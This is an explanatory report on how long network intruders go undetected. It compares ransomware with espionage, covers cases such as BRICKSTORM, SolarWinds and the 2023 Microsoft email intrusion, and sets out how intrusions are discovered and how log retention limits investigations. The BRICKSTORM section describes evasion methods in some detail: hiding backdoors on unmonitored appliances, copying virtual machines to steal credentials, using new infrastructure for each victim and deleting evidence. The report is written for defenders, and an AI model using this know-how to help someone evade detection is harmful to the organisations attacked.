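Research on software flaws gives some indirect evidence of how much goes unnoticed. A zero-day flaw is one that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it and can issue a fix. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that became public only later. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them had been used in zero-day attacks.

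These researchers more than doubled the number of known cases in their sample by looking back with better information. Their method could still find only flaws that had become public by the time of the study, in attacks whose files somebody had since recognised as malicious. The 312-day average is therefore right-truncated too, and the true average was probably longer.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, largely avoided that problem because their data came from a group that developed tools for exploiting secret flaws. The group gave them information on more than 200 flaws, about 40% of which were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart could therefore include the still-secret flaws as right-censored cases, meaning that each had stayed secret for at least as long as it had been observed. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9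 years on average after the group first found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

These are lifetimes of flaws, and an intrusion that relies on a secret flaw may be found much sooner, because the intruder still has to move around the network and copy data out, which may trip an alarm. Using 6.9 years as an estimate of dwell time would mean assuming that defenders notice an intrusion only when they learn of the flaw, which is clearly wrong for many of them. Both studies also describe the software and defences of their time. They do show that skilled attackers could often keep a way in secret for years, and that outsiders who counted only public cases missed many others.

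More direct evidence comes from intrusions that investigators found only after somebody published a way to look for them. SolarWinds customers had the SUNBURST backdoor on their servers for months before FireEye discovered it and they knew what to search for. An older campaign stayed hidden for much longer. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, widely believed to belong to the US National Security Agency, that included a script for checking whether other intruders' software was already on a computer. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, worked through the script's checks and in 2018 matched the 27th to a spying campaign unknown to the public. Its report, *DarkUniverse* (2019), dates the campaign from 2009 or earlier to 2017. Every public count of espionage campaigns in those eight years had left it out. Kaspersky identified about 20 victims and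 believed there had been many more.

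## Why espionage stays hidden far longer than ransomware

Ransomware attackers have to tell their victims about the attack, so an intrusion that goes to plan comes to light on a day the attacker chooses, whereas the spies behind DarkUniverse had nothing to gain by revealing theirs.

### The attacker picks the date

Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all its cases. Ransomware victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 41% of cases and heard about it from another outside party in 15%.

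The 44% probably understates how often the attacker decided when the dwell time would end. If staff arrive in the morning and none of the servers will start, they may call a responder before anyone finds the ransom note. That could count as the victim detecting the intrusion, even though the attacker chose when to disable the servers. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours.

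The steps before that go quickly. In Sophos' cases, attackers typically took 3.4 hours after getting in to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on many company networks. Across all types of attack, detection typically came less than two hours after the data left. That gap may be short because the transfer set off an alarm, or because the attackers copied the data as their last step before encrypting everything.

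Most ransomware attackers now steal data as well as encrypting it. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware incidents that Mandiant handled in 2025, up from 57% the year before. Stolen files let attackers threaten a victim even when it can restore its systems from backups. In one case the attackers searched the network for "cyber insurance", perhaps to find out how much the victim could afford to pay.

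### How much of the gap the ransom note explains

Mandiant's median time undetected is 9 days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. A rough calculation shows how much of that difference could come from attackers announcing themselves.

If ransomware intrusions come to light at a steady daily rate and announcements account for 44% of those discoveries, then without announcements the rate would fall to 56% of its level, and the median would rise from 9 days to about 16 (9 ÷ 0.56). If victims' own staff also noticed only because of the encryption, only the 15% of discoveries that came from outsiders would remain, and the median would be 60 days (9 ÷ 0.15).

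Both results are estimates. Attackers don't strike at a steady rate, and some outsiders probably learned of an attack only because the gang had published the stolen data, which would raise the second figure. Still, the ransom note probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between 9 and 122 days.

Sophos' figures also suggest that the absence of encryption doesn't fully explain why espionage stays hidden longer. In its incident-response work, criminals who encrypt nothing go undetected for a median of 6 days, compared with 5 days overall. But many of them hijack email accounts to steal money or send fraudulent messages in the victim's name, and recipients who complain can alert the victim to the intrusion.

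Ransomware attackers are also noisy before the encryption starts. Sadayappan and colleagues report that the attackers used off-the-shelf network scanners in about half of the intrusions and often switched off Windows' built-in antivirus software. In one case they tried to encrypt more than 500 computers. Any of this can set off an alarm, but a gang that needs only a few days can take the risk.

### Thieves who send no note

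Some criminals encrypt nothing and demand money only for keeping stolen data private. Bavi Sadayappan told CyberScoop that such cases grew from around 2% of the financially motivated incidents Google observed directly in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. These attackers still have to contact the victim to demand payment. If Mandiant's percentages are based on 412 cases, 54 of them ransomware, then attackers announced themselves in about 58 cases, and only about 24 of those were ransomware. Most of the other 34 were presumably demands over stolen data.

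Encryption reveals an attack at once, but copying files leaves them unchanged. An extortionist who only copies files can therefore delay the demand, and the dwell time continues until it arrives or somebody notices the theft. Sadayappan and colleagues think falling ransom income may be leading criminals to this kind of theft, and some gangs now offer their partners a service that leaves out the encryption. If this continues, criminal dwell times could lengthen even if defenders get no worse at finding intruders.

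An announcement can also be false. Gangs run leak sites, where they post the names and data of victims who refuse to pay. Sadayappan and colleagues found that some groups invented or exaggerated their claims, or reposted old ones. A company that appears on such a site may first have to find out whether anyone broke in.

Genuine announcements help with attribution as well as detection. Ransomware usually comes with a brand, and five brands accounted for 51% of Sophos' ransomware incidents. The most common, Akira, accounted for 23%. A brand alone doesn't identify the attackers, because they rent the software and switch brands when it suits them. But it gives investigators earlier attacks to compare and a group whose members the police may already be tracking.

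A thief who sends no ransom note leaves investigators no group name, ransomware or negotiation to study, which may be why Sophos couldn't attribute 84% of its data-theft cases. The unattributed share may be even higher among thieves who demanded no money, since some of the data-theft cases were ransomware attacks stopped before encryption, and those are presumably easier to attribute. But some thieves who appeared to make no demand may have made one, because clients don't have to tell Sophos about ransom demands.

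A short median dwell time is therefore a poor guide to how soon an organisation would notice a theft by someone who never announces it, or how likely the organisation would be to identify the thief.

### What a spy loses by being noticed

A spy's access produces information for as long as it lasts. Someone who can read a trade lawyer's email today can read the replies next week. Detection ends that access and can expose the spy's other operations, as FireEye's discovery of SUNBURST did.

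An invented example shows why a spy and a ransomware gang with the same skills would work differently. Each can use fast, loud methods with a 5% chance of detection each day, or slow, quiet ones with a 1% chance.

| | Loud methods | Quiet methods |
|---|---|---|
| Daily detection chance | 5% | 1% |
| Days a gang needs before it can encrypt | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that the gang gets that far undetected | 81% | 82% |
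| Average days until someone detects a spy | 20 | 100 |
| Documents the spy copies each day | 10 | 5 |
| Documents copied by the time of detection, on average | 200 | 500 |

The gang is about as likely to succeed with quiet methods as with loud ones, but loud methods let it move on to the next victim 16 days sooner. With quiet methods, the spy copies half as many documents a day but two and a half times as many in total.

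Access to one organisation can also give spies a way into others. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe spies who broke into companies that run software for other businesses. They have high confidence that the spies aimed to reach those businesses or their data. They also think the spies targeted technology companies partly to steal material that would help find zero-day flaws. Spies can use such flaws to break in elsewhere, so those who are discovered early may lose access to future targets as well as the documents they haven't copied yet.

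Intruders who earn a monthly salary have the same incentive to stay hidden. North Korean IT workers lose their pay when an employer finds out who they are, and in Mandiant's cases they had the same median dwell time as spies. Like ransomware gangs, they want money, but they earn it gradually. This suggests that dwell time depends less on whether intruders want money or secrets than on whether they benefit from staying.

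Some spies have less reason to stay. A spy who wants a single design and can copy it in an afternoon would only increase the risk of being caught by coming back the next day. Even if the spy never returns, the dwell time could still be years, because it runs until the intrusion is detected.

### How BRICKSTORM went unseen

Mandiant has investigated BRICKSTORM intrusions since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. Yoder and colleagues attribute them to UNC5221 and closely related threat clusters. UNC5221 has suspected links to China. An intrusion found between March and September 2025, after the average 393 days, would have begun between about February and August 2024.

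The spies put the backdoor on machines that companies rarely watch. Many companies rely heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers and servers and raises alarms. EDR usually can't run on edge devices, which are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways at the border of a network. It also can't run on many other appliances, which are machines that come with built-in software for a single job. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often have incomplete lists of their appliances and don't send the appliances' logs to the central system where security staff look for trouble.

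Many edge devices can also record the traffic that passes through them, which helps engineers diagnose faults. Mandiant reports that spies have used this function to collect data and unencrypted passwords without accessing a workstation or server, where EDR might have noticed them. Spies can also get onto these devices before a fix is available. Mandiant estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of 7 days before the maker releases a fix.

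From the first device, the BRICKSTORM spies often moved to VMware systems, which run many virtual machines, or simulated computers, on one physical machine. They logged in with valid usernames and passwords, which their malware on the first device had probably captured. In one case they used a password stored in a vault they had already opened. A log-on with the right password looks like an administrator starting work, so it may not trigger an alarm.

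The spies controlled the VMware system, which let them get around security software on the servers themselves. In at least two cases they made the system copy important virtual machines, including some that held login details for the whole organisation. The originals probably had security software, but it never ran on the copies because the spies never switched them on. They took the files they wanted from the copied disk and then deleted the copy. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the copy existed for less than half an hour.

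They also collected email through features that exist for legitimate use. Microsoft's cloud service lets an organisation authorise an application to read every mailbox, and the spies used applications with that permission to read the email of software developers, system administrators and people whose work related to China's economic and intelligence interests. To steal source code, they logged in to the victim's code repository and downloaded the code through its web page, as an employee would.

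Defenders can detect malware that reports to an outside server through its network traffic. When one victim finds a suspicious server address, others can search their own records for it. Yoder and colleagues never saw the BRICKSTORM spies use the same address or the same copy of the malware for two victims, so one victim's findings were of little direct use to another. Some copies sent their traffic through Cloudflare and Heroku, commercial hosting services with many legitimate customers. The spies also connected to victims' cloud accounts through ordinary commercial VPN services, and they seem to have had access to a network of hijacked home and small-office routers.

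The intruders removed evidence as they went. In one case they created an administrator account, installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor and deleted the account, all within 13 minutes. In several others the backdoor was no longer on the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups. By then the logs of the original break-in had often expired.

The spies mostly worked between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. In most of the United States it is evening and night, when fewer of the victims' staff would have been at work. The match with Beijing office hours fits the suspected link to China, although an intruder can choose hours to mislead investigators.

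Detection didn't always end the intrusion. In one case, after the victim had begun its investigation, the spies installed another copy of BRICKSTORM and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. Investigators looking for suspicious traffic before then would have seen none from that copy. Yoder and colleagues take this as proof that the spies were watching the response and adapting to it.

It is hard to say which of these methods mattered most, because the spies used them together. Ransomware attackers share several of them. Sadayappan and colleagues report that attackers got in with stolen passwords in 21% of the ransomware cases where the way in could be identified. Attackers also went after virtualisation systems in about 43% of all the cases, and they often deleted logs and gave their programs harmless-looking names. The clearest differences are that the BRICKSTORM spies kept their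 backdoor away from EDR, used a new address and a new copy of the malware for each victim, and did little to disrupt anyone's work. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of how well the criminals can hide, because most of them reveal themselves before anyone can learn how long their methods would have kept them hidden.

### Volt Typhoon and a case from 2026

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, has stayed hidden longer. CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported in a joint advisory in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Like the BRICKSTORM spies, it got in through edge devices and used valid accounts. It relied less on its own malware and more on administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so there was less for antivirus software to find.

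The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, whose victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or a war. Spying was probably not its main purpose. If the agencies are right, these weren't espionage intrusions in the strict sense, but the reason to stay hidden was at least as strong. An intruder waiting for a war may have nothing to show for the effort if it is discovered first, whereas a spy discovered after a year keeps a year's worth of documents.

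The five-year figure applies only to some of the victims, while BRICKSTORM's 393 days is an average, so the two can't be compared directly. If dwell times follow an exponential distribution with that mean, about 1 intrusion in 100 lasts longer than five years, so an advisory that draws on many victims could include a few such cases even if most ended much sooner.

In a newer case, spies used the same approach on another kind of appliance. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Volexity, a security company, had found BRICKSTORM on an unnamed victim's Egnyte Storage Sync system, which keeps local copies of files from a company's cloud storage. The spies had exploited a flaw that let someone with limited access to the system gain more control over it. Egnyte has since fixed the flaw. The spies also used two other malware families aimed at Linux, the operating system many appliances run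 on.

Volexity discovered that intrusion in September 2025, and the public account came about nine months later. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo and says it overlaps with UNC5221, the cluster behind the earlier BRICKSTORM cases. The case is therefore weak evidence that spies in general have taken up these methods, because one group, or a few related ones, may just have kept using them on a new product.

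### Where the pattern breaks down

State backing doesn't by itself make the dwell time long, and some state operations are fast and obvious. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya shut down companies' computers in many countries within hours. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya was meant to do damage, so the people who released it had no reason to hide its effects.

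Some criminals take their time. More than half of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases took longer than a week to be discovered. Sadayappan and colleagues describe one ransomware case in which the attackers had been inside for several weeks when they installed employee-monitoring software that can take screenshots and record the screen. They may have wanted to learn more about the victim before making demands.

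Noisy attacks can also go unnoticed. Another ransomware attacker tried to guess the passwords of a victim's remote-access accounts, on and off, for nearly a year before one guess worked. Password guessing usually fills the logs with failed attempts, so the victim had months of warning in its own records. None of that year counts towards the dwell time, because the attacker hadn't got in yet.

BRICKSTORM's 393 days is a mean and the 122 days for all espionage is a median, so BRICKSTORM intrusions didn't necessarily last three times as long as other espionage intrusions. If the durations were exponentially distributed, a mean of 393 days would correspond to a median of about 272 days, a little over twice the espionage median. Yoder and colleagues don't say how many cases they averaged.

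The average also leaves out organisations that still have BRICKSTORM on an appliance nobody checks, and it will rise if they turn out to have had it for years. Missing logs push the figure down as well. A company that finds the backdoor within days may deal with it alone, so Mandiant never counts its short dwell time, which pushes the average up. That probably matters less, since a company that can't run EDR on the affected device is unlikely to find the backdoor so quickly.

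## How hidden intrusions come to light

Spies who install the BRICKSTORM backdoor on a company appliance that nobody checks won't send a ransom note, so the company will learn of the intrusion only if somebody notices it. That person may work for another company or even another country's intelligence service.

### Who makes the discovery

Just over half of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases found the intrusion themselves.

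| Who revealed the intrusion | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 days |

The figure of 26 days comes from a chart, while Mandiant's text gives 25. Both figures almost certainly exclude intrusions that the attackers announced themselves. Half of those intrusions lasted a week or less, so including them would lower the median well below 25 days, unless very few of the other intrusions lasted between 7 and 25 days.

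In 2011, victims found only 6% of intrusions themselves. That share reached 62% in 2017, fell to 37% in 2022 and has since risen again. Ransomware, which made up 13% of the 2025 cases, doesn't distort the latest figures much. Mandiant reports those cases separately, and without them about 54% of victims found the intrusion themselves and 37% heard from an outside organisation.

Outsiders can warn only victims who haven't already found the intruder. This excludes many short intrusions, so the longer median for outside warnings doesn't mean that outsiders are slow.

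The shares also reflect how each victim learned of its intrusion, which can differ from how anyone first noticed the campaign. If a company finds a backdoor in its own network and warns 30 others that have the same one, a responder who handles all 31 cases will record one internal discovery and 30 external notifications, even though all 31 came to light through the same observation. Something similar happened in the SolarWinds campaign and the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's servers.

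### An alarm that somebody followed up

In late November 2020, an alert at FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone. The phone would receive the codes that staff needed, along with a password, to log in from outside. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, he called it a "severity-zero alert", apparently meaning the lowest priority. Somebody asked the employee anyway, and he said he hadn't registered a second phone.

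An alarm of this kind needs a system that records the event, a rule that flags it and a person with time to check it. Staff time is often the scarcest of the three. Suppose 1,000 new phones are registered at a company in a year, and one of them belongs to an intruder. If staff check one registration in ten, they have a 10% chance of checking the intruder's. Checking them all, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, nearly all of it spent on legitimate registrations.

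FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. The intruder had tailored its methods to the company and gone after particular people and information, which suggested a foreign intelligence service. FireEye announced the breach on December 8 without knowing how the intruder had got in. After running out of almost every other lead, its staff examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers, took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST.

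Intruders went undetected at SolarWinds for about 22 months. They went undetected at FireEye for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. If they got into FireEye through SUNBURST, they were there for at most about eight months before being found, because SolarWinds began shipping the infected updates in late March 2020.

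By then the intruder had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as The Washington Times (2021) reported from a Senate hearing. Mandia said that the victims didn't know until the police or a business partner told them. At the hearing, Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the intrusion. In January 2021 he had said that the intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye hadn't revealed it, according to The Record.

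Warner's claim is easy to believe, partly because he made it only about a month after the disclosure. SolarWinds, a customer and two security companies had already investigated one suspicious event without finding the backdoor. It is harder to say whether it would have stayed hidden for years. Of roughly 100 hacked organisations, only FireEye discovered it in about eight months. If the others together had been just as likely to find SUNBURST, the next discovery would have taken about another eight months on average. But one discovery is a poor basis for an estimate, most of those organisations don't analyse software professionally, and the intruder might have left before anyone else found the backdoor.

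The phone alert alone would not have exposed the campaign. If FireEye had removed the intruder and stopped investigating on December 8, it would have solved its own immediate problem, but SolarWinds' other customers would have gone on running the backdoor.

### A log that few victims had

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major incidents. The Board says the group is affiliated with China and was after intelligence. The group's victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department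 alone.

The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft uses to certify that a user has logged in. With it, the group could forge that certification and open a mailbox without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to open company and government mailboxes too.

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the mail system on June 15. The next day, a custom rule they called "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The staff had used MailItemsAccessed, a Microsoft log of mailbox access, to work out which applications normally opened the department's mail, and the rule checked the log for departures from that pattern.

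The staff could easily have dismissed the alerts, because the rule had produced false alarms before and this activity could have passed for normal. They rated it a moderate event but still looked into it and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday before a holiday weekend.

Few if any of the other victims could have done the same, because Microsoft provided the log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, which the Commerce Department didn't have. Microsoft switched on the extra logging there after the intrusion, but it couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. CISA later reproduced the intruder's method of taking the mail and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating entries in the log, so anyone who had the log and watched it properly had a chance of catching the group.

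Monitoring the log properly takes work, however. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department had three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access when it designed its rules. Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for the enhanced logging, and in July 2023 the company moved to offer it for free, as CIO Dive reported. That gives more customers the data, but they still need someone to write the rules and investigate the alerts.

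The dwell time depends on whose network is meant.

| Intrusion | First known access | Detection | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department mailboxes | June 13 | June 15 | 2 days |
| Commerce Department mailboxes | June 6 | June 23, when Microsoft warned the department | 17 days |
| The whole email campaign | May 15 or earlier | June 15 | at least 31 days |
| Theft of the signing key | unknown | June 26 | unknown |

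The Commerce figure would have been 2 days if investigators had relied on Microsoft's first report, which put the earliest access at June 21. Later logs moved that date to June 6. The whole campaign may also have started earlier than reported, because Microsoft dated its start from logs that it normally kept for only 30 days.

Without the State Department's alerts, the group could probably have gone on reading mail for months. The Board names no other victim that noticed anything before Microsoft's warnings. Microsoft had no alarm for forged certificates, although the Board thinks one could probably have revealed or stopped the attack. The key wasn't about to expire either. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing keys of that type and had no system to warn staff about old ones. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection.

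The anomalies of June 15 might have led the department's staff to the intruder even without the Big Yellow Taxi rule, but the Board doesn't explain what those anomalies were.

### Searching when no alarm has gone off

Security staff can also search for intruders without waiting for an alert, which they call threat hunting. The spies who used BRICKSTORM changed their addresses and files for each victim, so those reported by other victims are little help in finding them. Yoder and colleagues therefore published a list of behaviours to look for, and each search depends on a particular kind of record.

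| Behaviour to look for | Records needed |
|---|---|
| An appliance connects to internet addresses that its maker doesn't control | Firewall and other network logs |
| An appliance logs in to a Windows computer | EDR data and Windows log-on records |
| An application reads the mail of important staff over several days | Microsoft 365 audit log, including MailItemsAccessed |
| Somebody copies a virtual machine that holds passwords, then deletes the copy | VMware event logs |

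Before any of this, the organisation needs a complete list of its appliances. Yoder and colleagues suggest scanning the network for machines that respond but never appear in EDR reports. The scan may reveal trial equipment that a salesperson left behind, or devices that somebody was supposed to retire.

The searches also turn up innocent activity, so a hunter has to know what is normal on that network. For example, a remote-access gateway may log in to a Windows server to look up a user's account, and a security scanner may log in to hundreds of machines. Mandiant recommends ranking data to find outliers, for example by listing how often each account performs a certain action and examining the rarest cases. This can reveal a method nobody has described before, whereas a search for a specific behaviour is usually possible only after an earlier victim has found an intruder who behaved that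 way.

Hunters can sometimes find malware in backups after the spies have removed it. Yoder and colleagues supplied YARA rules, which are patterns of text or code that identify a family of malicious programs, and some backup systems can check every stored copy against these rules. The team knows of several organisations that found BRICKSTORM this way.

A backup scan works only if the organisation backed up the right machine at the right time. Suppose a company backs up an appliance on the first of each month. A backdoor that spies install on March 3 and remove on March 28 won't be in any copy. If they leave it until April 2, the April copy will contain it, and the company can find it for as long as it keeps that copy. The method therefore suits long espionage intrusions well, provided someone has already published the pattern to look for.

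### A warning from another victim or a government

An outsider can warn a victim only after detecting the intrusion and identifying the victim. In the 2023 case, only Microsoft could identify most of the people whose mail the group had read. Its contracts and the law limited what it could tell the government without their consent. The FBI received a list of the affected accounts on July 10, more than three weeks after the State Department's alerts.

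The victim then has to believe the warning. Microsoft sent text messages, emails and pop-up notices, and some recipients took them for spam. Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, received an email telling him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account. After hearing such stories, the FBI decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

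Some warnings never go out because the first victim keeps quiet. Mandia told the House committees that companies fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity if they disclose a breach. He suggested a confidential scheme modelled on the one that lets American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems without punishment. Sharing such information can help other victims find an intrusion. FireEye published ways to detect SUNBURST on December 13, the day after it told SolarWinds, and any SolarWinds customer could then search its own servers.

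### When stolen material turns up

Microsoft discovered the theft of the signing key because somebody used the key. On June 26, 2023, its investigators realised that the certificates used to open victims' mailboxes carried a genuine Microsoft signature but hadn't come from Microsoft's system. Nine months later, when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, they still hadn't established how or when the key was stolen.

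Microsoft suspects that the theft of the key is connected to an earlier intrusion, between April and August 2021, when the same group got into its corporate network through an engineer's account. The Board found no direct evidence for this. If Microsoft is right, the theft went unnoticed for about two years, and it might never have been noticed if the group hadn't used the key.

FireEye knew what the intruder had accessed, including the tools the company used to test customers' defences by imitating real attackers. It released more than 500 countermeasures to help others detect or block the tools, and it kept watching for them. By February 2021 it had seen no sign that any attacker had used them. This doesn't show that nobody did, since a thief could study the tools in private.

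Extortionists sometimes reveal a theft by claiming to have the data. In September 2025, criminals using the name CL0P emailed organisations to say they had stolen documents from their Oracle business software. When Mandiant investigated related cases, it found break-ins from August and attempts from July.

This route works only if the owner can recognise the material and the thief uses it where someone can see. A forged log-on has to pass through the victim's own systems, but a spy can read a stolen report without the owner noticing, and a thief could run a stolen AI model in private.

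### When someone is already watching the attacker

An intelligence agency that has broken into the attackers' own computers can know who they are before it sees whom they attack.

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD reportedly spied on Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, AIVD hackers broke into a computer network in a university building near Red Square in the summer of 2014. They could follow the group's work, and they also got into the security camera that recorded everyone who entered the group's room. The AIVD compared the pictures with photographs of known Russian spies and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group.

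In November 2014 the Dutch saw the group prepare an attack on the US State Department, using the stolen login details of several civil servants, and alerted the National Security Agency's representative in The Hague. The Russians got into the department's unclassified network, but on this account their dwell time was close to zero. American defenders fought them for 24 hours. The Dutch told the Americans which servers the Russians were using to control their malware, and the Americans cut off access to each one.

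Even so, the warning did not prevent all the damage. Before the defenders drove them out, the Russians used their access to send an email to someone at the White House. The recipient followed a link and entered a password, which let the Russians into the White House's network as well. The Dutch also saw the group attack the Democratic Party the following year and alerted the Americans, who took months to understand what the warning meant.

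The story rests mainly on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD declined to respond. The Dutch interior minister also declined to address it, according to AP. The outline is plausible, but outsiders can't check details such as how much of the American response depended on Dutch help.

A government that wants to detect intrusions this way needs legal authority to hack foreign networks and people skilled enough to do it without getting caught. The Dutch team spent weeks preparing. The government also has to pick the right target, and de Volkskrant calls it something of a fluke that the AIVD obtained such useful information. Even then, it can lose access if the attackers change their methods or simply install a different firewall. The Dutch kept their access for one to two and a half years.

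The agency must also be willing to share what it sees, even though each warning can reveal to the attackers that someone is watching them. American officials told the press that a "western ally" had helped, which angered the Dutch services and made them more cautious about sharing intelligence.

A victim can't arrange for a friendly agency to be inside the intruder's network, and it probably won't know whether one is. A private company may be less likely than the State Department to get a warning, because an agency may stay silent to protect its source. The US government later blamed the SVR for SolarWinds too. According to the newspaper's dates, the Dutch could no longer watch Cozy Bear by early 2017, about two years before the intruder first got into SolarWinds.

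## What evidence is left when a long intrusion is found

When a company learns that spies have been in its network, investigators try to work out who they are, how they got in and what they took. They rely heavily on records that the company may have deleted months earlier. Late discovery can therefore weaken an attribution as well as delay it.

### How long each kind of evidence lasts

Log retention is how long an organisation keeps its records of activity before deleting them. There is no universal standard, so the periods below are common settings or official minimums.

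| Evidence | What it can reveal | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a running machine | Programs the intruder never saved to disk | Until the machine restarts |
| Full copies of network traffic | The content that crossed the network | 72 hours under a 2021 US federal rule |
| Firewall logs | Which machines connected to which addresses | 7 days by default on some firewalls, 24 hours on others |
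| Other network logs and log-on records | Which account logged in, when and from where | Often 90 days |
| Microsoft's cloud audit log | Who opened which mailbox | 180 days by default, formerly 90 |
| Files on disk | Malware, altered settings and file dates | Until somebody deletes or overwrites them |
| Backups | What was on a disk on an earlier date | As long as the owner keeps the copy |
| Other companies' records | Activity on rented servers or hosted email | Up to that company |

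The firewall periods come from Sophos, and Mandiant calls 90 days the standard for logs. CISA announced the longer default for Microsoft's audit log.

The most detailed evidence often disappears first. A full copy of network traffic may contain the stolen document itself, whereas a firewall log usually gives little more than times and addresses. But full copies take up a lot of storage, and the memorandum *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) required agencies to keep them for only 72 hours. A CISA spokesperson said in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) that three days is enough to check whether an alert is real and limits the cost.

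Edge devices, where spies often hide, keep especially little evidence. Mandiant reports that these devices have minimal storage and that owners can rarely take them out of service, so investigators often can't examine their files in the usual way. An administrator who restarts a malfunctioning firewall may unknowingly erase the only evidence of an intruder.

Intruders who want their malware to survive a restart usually have to leave something on disk. The BRICKSTORM spies edited appliances' startup scripts to launch the backdoor. In one case they also loaded a password-stealing program entirely into a VMware server's memory. A restart would presumably have removed both the program and the evidence of it.

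Windows servers keep a User Access Log of attempted connections, which Yoder and colleagues say often goes back much further than the ordinary Windows logs. It includes failed attempts, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone got in. But if an entry shows an appliance trying to log in to a file server a year ago, investigators know where to look next.

### The coverage ratio

Dividing log retention by dwell time gives the share of an intrusion that the logs cover, up to a maximum of 100%:

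coverage ratio = log retention ÷ dwell time

If a company keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion after 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, the logs cover about 23% of the intrusion. They cover about 74% of a 122-day intrusion, the espionage median. Firewall logs kept for seven days cover about 6% of the same 122-day intrusion.

The oldest log entries expire first, so the record of the beginning is lost. In the 393-day case the first 303 days are missing, and in the 122-day case the first 32 are. The break-in happened on the first day, so neither company has a log of it, even though the remaining logs cover about three times as large a share of the shorter intrusion.

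The ratio for an average intrusion can be misleading, because the logs either include the break-in or they don't. If BRICKSTORM dwell times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 393 days, logs kept for r days would include the break-in in a fraction 1 − e^(−r/393) of intrusions.

| Log retention | Coverage of a 122-day intrusion | Coverage of a 393-day intrusion | Share of BRICKSTORM break-ins still in the logs |
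|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 90 days | 74% | 23% | 20% |
| 180 days | 100% | 46% | 37% |
| 12 months | 100% | 93% | 60% |
| 30 months | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A company that keeps logs for a year has records covering 93% of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, but in about two cases out of five the logs would not go back far enough to show the break-in.

These figures also assume that someone stops systems from deleting logs as soon as the intrusion is detected. If a responder arrives three days later and the firewall has kept overwriting its seven-day log, the log goes back only four days before detection, or 3% of a 122-day intrusion.

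Logs are more likely to cover the whole of a short criminal attack. The median dwell time in Sophos' cases is three days, so a seven-day log would cover all of a typical attack, but a 24-hour log would cover only a third of it. Even so, missing logs were one of the most common problems Sophos found in its 2025 cases. The main cause was still that logs were unavailable, but cases where logs weren't kept long enough doubled in a year. Sophos attributes the rise largely to firewalls that keep logs for only seven days or 24 hours by default. Some of these firewalls may not have room for more, so their owners would have to send the logs elsewhere.

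### The unknown way into BRICKSTORM victims

Mandiant's investigators struggled to establish how the BRICKSTORM spies got in. In many cases, the intrusion had lasted longer than the logs were kept, and no traces of the break-in remained. In at least one case, they could show that the spies had exploited a zero-day flaw. They also found that the spies had used several other edge devices early on, but found no definitive evidence that a flaw had let them in. Yoder and colleagues conclude from this partial evidence that the group concentrates on edge devices and remote-access systems.

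A victim that doesn't know how spies got in can't be sure it has shut them out. If they used a secret flaw, the maker of the device may not know there is anything to fix, and other customers remain exposed.

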